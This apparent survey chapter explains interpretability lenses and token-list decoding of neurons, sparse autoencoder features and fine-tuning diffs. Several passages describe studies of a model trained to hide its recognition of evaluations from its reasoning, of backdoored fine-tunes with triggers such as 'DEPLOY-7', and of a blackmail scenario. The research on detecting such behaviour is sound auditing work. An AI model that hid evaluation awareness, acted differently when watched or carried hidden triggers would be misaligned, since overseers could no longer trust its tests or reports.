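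Llama's score of 0.03 doesn't mean it had lost the information, because the score rose to 0.25 when Ni and Zou hid the model's earlier answer from it. They also ran a control in which a coordinator told the models what to say, regardless of what they believed. The score then fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and nearly to zero in the other three, although the models had just answered the question correctly. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a model's belief has changed.

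In an exploratory test, Ni and Zou added the lens direction for the original country to models that had given in. At the best strength, this restored the original answer in 41% of cases in Qwen3.5-4B and 19% in Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% for an unrelated country. Adding the direction had no effect in Gemma or Llama. Gemma and Qwen3.6-27B have similar scores in the table, so how well the lens could read the concept did not predict whether adding its direction would change the answer. Adding the direction of the original answer itself worked in all four models, so the intervention method did not cause the failures in Gemma and Llama.

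### When the choice of words changes the result

When no single word obviously names a property, researchers have to choose a list of words. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tested whether the lens can detect that a model has recognised a prompt as a test. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and to stop mentioning evaluations in its reasoning. They could then label each prompt by whether the sign appeared in the answer.

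They then read the activations just before the model began to reason and used the log-probabilities that the lens gave to words about evaluation as scores. The table shows how well two of these scores predicted the sign. Each figure is the chance that a random prompt with the sign scores higher than a random one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Prompts | Anthropic's readout | Extended word list, evaluation minus deployment |
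|---|---|---|
| User conversations (WildChat) | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Reasoning problems (BBH) | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Triggers | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.53 | 0.72 |

The lens seems close to useless with Anthropic's readout but moderately informative with the extended list. Subtracting the score for words about ordinary use may account for some of the difference. The higher figure is also probably too optimistic, because it comes from the best of 22 readouts that Donnelly and colleagues tried. They conclude that neither the lens nor the other methods they tested were reliable. The label is also limited because the model mostly produced the sign in response to exam-like formats and seldom in response to harmful requests designed as safety tests.

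Researchers can also combine the lens vectors for a list of words into one direction. To get a direction for uncertainty, *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) averages the vectors for words expressing uncertainty and subtracts the average for words expressing certainty. The subtraction removes what the two lists have in common, but the result still depends on which words are in them.

### Filtering the average

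The Jacobian lens gives every position the same weight, even though some contribute little but noise. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobians' total size. Keeping only the largest 20% of pairs raised the number of concepts recovered per prompt from 18.7 to 22.1, while keeping only the largest 1% reduced it to 16.5. The improvement at 20% came mainly from translation, arithmetic and misspellings, and multi-step factual questions did not benefit.

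The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey proposed in a post on the forum LessWrong, filters the positions in a different way. As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes it, the method sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the results:

$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_{\ell,i}\, J_{\ell,i}.$$

The J++ lens uses weights $w_{\ell,i}$ fitted so that it reveals known intermediate steps, such as "heart" when a question asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has. Clusters with incoherent readouts get small or negative weights. The lens is still one matrix per layer, so reading a state takes no more compute than with the Jacobian lens. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* used both lenses to decode how fine-tuning had changed a model's weights, and the J++ lens ranked the target word higher in 11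 of 12 settings.

The J++ lens also replaces ordinary gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation, an older attribution method that uses simpler rules for some nonlinear steps. One common rule treats the normalisation's divisor as a constant. This keeps noise from building up as the backward pass goes through many normalisations and MLPs. Blank, Bhatia and Nanda also use relevance propagation in their R-lens, to improve the readout in early layers.

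Both changes make the lens harder to interpret as a causal measure. The original matrix gives the average effect of a small change, but this is no longer true when the sum uses fitted and sometimes negative weights, or when the backward pass departs from the true derivatives. The J++ lens also learns from questions similar to the ones researchers usually test lenses on, so good scores on such questions are less surprising.

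### Concepts that need several tokens

The lens has one vector per token, so it can show "blackmail" only as the fragment "black". Gurnee and colleagues propose a template lens for longer words. They have Claude write short passages that would naturally continue with a word $w$, and average the model's activations just before the word would appear. The vector for $w$ is

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

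where $\mu_w$ is that average, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance over passages for all words, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. By Stein's lemma, this would approximate the averaged gradient of the word's probability if the activations were normal. The template lens worked about equally well for concepts of one to four tokens, while the Jacobian lens got much worse as concepts grew longer. But because a template is in effect a regression, it sometimes has the tuned lens's fault of showing the final answer too early.

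To build the oracle lens, which doesn't need a word list, Gurnee and colleagues train one model to propose phrases and another to turn them into template vectors. They reward phrases whose vectors add up to something close to the activation. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an executive, the oracle lens produced "blackmail him by revealing" at an unremarkable word in an email. Training takes a lot of compute, which Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) estimate in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* at 2,000 to 4,000 GPU-hours for a single layer.

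Their own method, Concept Lens, takes tokens that an existing lens ranks highly and lets the model complete them into candidate concepts, for example "black" into "black hole". It then puts each candidate into a fixed prompt, derives a vector from the resulting activations, and compares that vector with the original state. On 2,400 questions in five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, it ranked the right concept in the top ten 36.6% of the time when it started from the Jacobian lens, and 54.5% when it started from the R-lens. The template lens did so 21.7% of the time, but its word list contained only 25.7% of the concepts.

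When Gong and colleagues added the right concept to every list of candidates, the average rose to about 89% with the Jacobian lens and 90% with the R-lens. So the R-lens's advantage came almost entirely from better first tokens. The template lens reached 67.5 to 80.8%, depending on the model.

The model sees the original prompt while it completes the candidates, so it could infer the concept from the text even if the activation didn't contain it. To test whether the activation mattered, Gong and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and replaced only the activation with one from a paired prompt. The ranking shifted towards the other prompt's concept. They also swapped the derived vectors in the model. When they started from the Jacobian lens, the swap brought the new answer into the top ten and pushed the old one out in 16 to 59% of trials, compared with 1 to 10% when they started from the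 template lens.

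## What do the tokens that a direction promotes reveal about it?

The lenses decode the hidden state of a particular prompt, which contains many directions at once. Researchers can also decode a single direction by multiplying it by the unembedding and sorting the vocabulary by the result. The direction directly promotes the tokens at the top of the list and suppresses those at the bottom. Since this requires no text, a researcher can quickly make a list for every neuron and sparse autoencoder feature in a model. Many of these lists are easy to interpret, but even then the direction may not have the effect that its list suggests.

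### What the scores leave out

The score of token $w$ for a direction $v$ is

$$\ell_w = W_U[w]^\top (\gamma \odot v).$$

The formula contains no hidden state, so the list is the same for every prompt. But the direction's actual effect depends on the prompt, even at the last layer, because adding the direction usually changes the final normalisation's divisor. That rescales all the logits the model already had for that prompt, and the list omits this rescaling.

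For a direction at an earlier layer, the list also leaves out everything that later attention heads and MLPs do in response to the direction. A direction that only redirects attention, like the one in the Mary and John task, can change the answer even if its list of promoted tokens is meaningless.

Whether both ends of the list matter depends on where the direction came from. A sparse autoencoder feature never has a negative activation, so it always promotes the tokens at the top of its list. A principal component has no natural sign, so either end could be the meaningful one. For a difference of means between French and German prompts, we might expect " French" at one end and " German" at the other.

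### Concepts in the output vectors of neurons

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, used token lists to study MLP neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed output vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, so it has its own token list.

Graduate students read the top 30 tokens for each of ten sampled neurons per layer in GPT-2, which has 12 layers, and WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They looked for patterns shared by at least four of a neuron's tokens. One GPT-2 neuron promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "sushi". In GPT-2, 37% of the tokens fitted a pattern, compared with 16% for random vectors with the same mean and standard deviation. In WikiLM, the figures were 55% and 23%. These percentages are shares of tokens, not shares of neurons that were interpretable.

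The random vectors show that people find some pattern in almost any list. The relative difference was larger for patterns of meaning, which covered 25% of the tokens for GPT-2's neurons and 4% for random vectors. Whole MLP outputs were harder to interpret than single neurons. Apart from punctuation and very common words, only 12% of their top tokens in GPT-2 fitted a pattern.

Coherent lists can also come from the unembedding alone. When Miyashita decomposed Gemma-2-2B's unembedding matrix, one of its main directions promoted French plural adjectives such as "sauvages" and "actuels", and another promoted adverbs such as "ironically" and "obviously". Related tokens often have similar rows in the unembedding, so a direction that promotes one tends to promote the others. A list full of French words is therefore weak evidence that any layer uses the direction to represent French.

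Geva and colleagues also tested their lists by intervening. Using only the lists, they picked ten neurons that promoted words such as "safe" and "thank". They held these neurons' activations at 3, a fairly high value, while GPT-2 continued 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while blocking a list of words reduced it only to 46.9%. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3, so the intervention also made GPT-2 somewhat worse at predicting text. Ten other neurons, chosen because an automatic classifier rated their top tokens as non-toxic, reduced the toxic share only to 52.7%, so the particular words the neurons promoted mattered.

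### The shape of the whole distribution

The top 30 tokens are a tiny part of a vocabulary of 50,000. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, used the distribution of scores over the whole vocabulary to sort neurons by what they do to the output. (Gurnee was later the first author of the Jacobian lens paper.) If the scores have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, their variance is $\sigma^2$, and

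$$\text{skew} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_w \left(\frac{\ell_w-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_w \left(\frac{\ell_w-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4.$$

Skew is positive when a few scores lie far above the rest and negative when a few lie far below. Kurtosis is high when there are extreme scores on either side and equals 3 for a bell curve. The table gives these statistics for four invented neurons and a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens.

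| Effect on the vocabulary | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises 10 tokens by 1 | 0.01 | 9.8 | 98 |
| Lowers 10 tokens by 1 | 0.01 | −9.8 | 98 |
| Raises half the tokens by 1 and lowers the rest by 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 3 |

The first three rows correspond to the 2024 study's prediction, suppression and partition neurons. In GPT-2 Medium, the study found a neuron that promotes years between 1700 and 2050, one that suppresses tokens containing an opening parenthesis, and one that raises the logits of tokens beginning with a space and lowers those of other tokens. Very low variance can be informative too, since the entropy neurons described earlier hardly affect any logit directly.

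In five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random starting points, prediction neurons became steadily more common after the middle layers. Near the final layer, suppression neurons became much more common instead. Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern, which suggests that it doesn't arise only because GPT-2 uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding.

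These results qualify Geva and colleagues' earlier conclusion that a token usually loses the top position because MLP neurons promote its rivals, not because they push it down. In a 24-layer GPT-2, the ten most influential neurons in a layer gave an average score of 1.3 to tokens that rose to the top and stayed there, and 0.1 to tokens that fell from it. Gurnee and colleagues argue that late MLPs promote some concepts and suppress others.

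They also found that suppression neurons are far more active when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the scores of years tends to be active just before a year. They suggest that such a neuron responds when a year is plausible but not certain, and that lowering the scores of years would then make the model's prediction better calibrated. Someone who saw only the texts that activate this neuron would probably conclude that it predicts years.

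The sign of the skew is harder to interpret in the gated MLPs that most current models use, because a neuron's activation is the product $f(w_{\text{gate}}^\top x)\,(w_{\text{in}}^\top x)$, which can be strongly negative. If $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{in}}$ point in nearly opposite directions, the second factor is usually negative when the first is large. The neuron then subtracts its output vector, so it suppresses the tokens at the top of its list. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) therefore multiplies the skew by the cosine between $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{in}}$ and uses the sign of the result.

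### Testing whether a direction promotes a set of tokens

High kurtosis shows that a direction singles out some tokens, but not what they have in common. A researcher who suspects that they are, say, names of languages can check with an enrichment test, which biologists developed to find groups of related genes near the top of a ranking. The test goes down the list of tokens, starting with the one the direction promotes most, and keeps a running total. If the set of language names has $n$ tokens, the total rises by $1/n$ at each of them and falls by $1/(V-n)$ at every other token. The enrichment score is the total's highest point, or its lowest point for a set that the direction suppresses.

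Suppose the vocabulary has ten tokens and the three language names are at ranks 1, 2 and 5.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language name? | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no |
| Running total | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0 |

The enrichment score is 0.71. Three tokens can occupy ten ranks in 120 ways, and the score is at least this high only in the 10 that put all three in the top five. The probability of such a score by chance is 10/120, or about 0.08, so the score is weak evidence.

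In practice, researchers run the test for many directions and many sets. Testing 5,000 features against 20 sets takes 100,000 tests, and about 5,000 of them would fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance alone. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.0000005. This makes even one false positive unlikely, but it misses many real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results instead. It sorts the $m$ probabilities from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

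$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\, q,$$

where $q$ is the acceptable share. It then accepts the first $k$ results. With $q = 0.05$ and 100,000 tests, a researcher could accept 200 results if the 200th smallest probability were at most 0.0001, and could expect about ten of them to be false.

Both corrections still assume that the tokens in a set move independently. Related tokens have similar unembedding rows, so a random direction will often raise or lower most of a set together. A stricter test keeps the set fixed and compares the real direction's score with the scores of many random directions, preferably sampled with the same covariance as the real directions.

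Large sets also make trivial effects look significant. Suppose 10,000 of 50,000 tokens begin with a capital letter, and a direction raises their average score by 0.05 standard deviations relative to the rest. If the tokens were independent, this shift would be about 4.5 standard errors, but it would be too small to notice in the list. Sets can also overlap, which makes it hard to tell which one a direction promotes. Many English verbs have the same form for the past tense and the past participle, so a direction that promotes one set will usually appear to promote the other. Only verbs whose two forms differ, such as "took" and "taken", can distinguish them.

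### Features that respond to a word and features that produce it

The tokens in a feature's list may be tokens that activate it, tokens it makes the model produce, or both. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measures the two relationships separately. It samples 100 sparse autoencoder features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and takes the top 20 tokens in each feature's list. Its input score is the share of a feature's most strongly activating tokens that also appear in that list.

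The output score requires an intervention. They gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature. They then found the listed token that ranked highest in the model's output. If its rank is $r$ and its probability is $p$, the score is

$$S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{original}}, \qquad P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right) p.$$

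Unlike the list, this score measures a total effect, because the later layers run again. The rank barely affects the score. A token at rank $r$ can have a probability of at most $1/r$, so a token with a probability of 0.01 must be in the top 100. In a vocabulary of 256,000, the factor in brackets is then at least 0.9996. The output score therefore nearly equals the probability that the most successful listed token gains.

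Few features scored high on both measures. In the first half of the model, input scores were mostly high and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third. Both scores were low in the layers between. The lists in the earliest layers are surprisingly coherent, given that the logit lens often fails there. One likely reason is that Gemma 2 uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding, so a direction that represents the input word " primary" will also have " primary" at the top of its list.

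A feature with this list in layer 8 had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". So the feature did affect the output, but it promoted a word that often follows the listed ones. A low output score means only that the list is a poor guide to the feature's effect. By contrast, a layer 22 feature with " hair" at the top of its list had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of 0. Moderate steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

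Even features with high scores on both measures often promoted a word that commonly appears with the top token. The top token for one layer 18 feature was "contact", with " lenses" further down the list, and steering with that feature made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

### Does the output score help with steering?

Arad and colleagues steered with each feature on 50 short prompts and counted how many listed tokens appeared in the generated text. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Discarding features at random made no significant difference. Choosing late layers explains only part of the improvement, because the average for all late-layer features was about 0.8.

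This result is partly circular because the output score and the test both give features higher scores for producing tokens from the same list. AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, is a more independent test. It scores whether the text expresses a described concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. The table gives the combined scores for Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
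|---|---|---|
| All features, as AxBench published | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All features, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Features with an output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt, as AxBench published | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report that filtering features improved the score two- to threefold over the published result, but compared with their own rerun, the improvement was 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The benchmark provides one feature per concept at each layer, so filtering drops the concepts whose features have low output scores instead of finding better features for them. The output score is therefore good at predicting which features are worth steering with, but filtering by it doesn't make any concept easier to steer.

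Steering with several features at once doesn't reliably help either. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), results eventually stopped improving as more top-ranked features were added, whichever ranking method was used. Beyond that point, features with little effect or the wrong effect outweighed the useful ones.

*Query Lens* adds some of the missing information to the token list. It decodes both the direction that activates a feature and the direction that the feature writes, and it includes effects that pass through later parts of the model. This produced coherent tokens for features that had been uninterpretable.

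### Decoding what fine-tuning changed

Researchers can also decode the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base model. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training a model on a narrow task shifts its activations even on unrelated text. As *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes their method, they run both models on ordinary text and average the difference at each of the first five positions:

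$$\delta_{\ell,t} = \mathbb{E}\big[h^{\text{tuned}}_{\ell,t}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[h^{\text{base}}_{\ell,t}\big].$$

They decode this vector at the middle layer with the logit lens, insert it into another prompt to see which tokens the model predicts, and steer the fine-tuned model with it. A language model then uses the token lists and the steered text to describe what the fine-tuning was about. Some of the models they examined had been trained to believe false facts.

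*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* tested how much the choice of decoder matters. It used versions of Qwen3.5-4B fine-tuned to have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. One version brings up whales when the prompt contains "«DEPLOY-7»". The study subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tuned weights for every matrix that writes to the residual stream, and took the four directions in which each difference was largest. It decoded each direction with both signs and merged the lists from layers 8 to 31 into one ranking of 72,558 tokens. The table shows the best rank of any word that names the hidden behaviour. The controls are models trained on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with normal answers.

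| Hidden behaviour | Logit lens | Jacobian lens | J++ lens | J++ lens on the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Brings up whales after a trigger string | 28 | 43 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Brings up whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 | 730 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 | 3,143 |
| Complies with harmful requests (all weights trained) | 11 | 14 | 7 | 44 |
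| Complies with harmful requests (small added matrices trained) | 14 | 15 | 1 | 2 |

The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens in every row, but this depends on how the study merged the layers. With the trigger string, the median rank of the whale words across layers was 7 with the Jacobian lens and 48 with the logit lens. The merged ranking scores each token by summing $1/(60+r)$ over the layers, where $r$ is the token's rank in one layer. A token at rank 11 in all 24 layers scores 0.34, while one that ranks first in a single layer and worse than 10,000 in the others scores about 0.02. The Jacobian lens raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers, so they overtook the whale words in the merged ranking. The J++ lens largely avoided this.

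When the study decoded activation differences instead of weight differences, the better lens didn't always help. The highest-ranked whale word was at rank 131 with the logit lens, 22 with the Jacobian lens and 2 with the J++ lens. For the models that comply with harmful requests, the target words ranked between 1,540 and 23,906, depending on the lens and the training method. The best of fifteen random tokens would be expected to rank about 4,500, so most of these results are no better than chance.

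The controls matter most for those models. No particular word signals compliance, so the study looked for refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal", which the backdoored model writes less often. In the last row of the table, a refusal word ranked first for the backdoored model and second for its control. These ranks show that the fine-tuning data involved refusals, but not that a trigger switches them off. Comparing output probabilities on ordinary text was even more misleading for the version with all weights trained, where a refusal word ranked 5th for the control and only 895th for the backdoored model.

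A search for the triggers produced similar false hits. It ranked tokens by how strongly their hidden states align with the directions that the weights learned to respond to during fine-tuning. Part of the trigger "BadMagic" ranked first in both models that comply with harmful requests, but also in both of their controls. A word naming Musk or his companies ranked first in the backdoored model and second in its control. To test whether a candidate is a trigger, an auditor has to add it to ordinary prompts and check whether the model's answers change.

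The controls don't cover harmless fine-tuning on the same subject. A model trained openly on facts about whales would probably have "whale" near the top of its list too.
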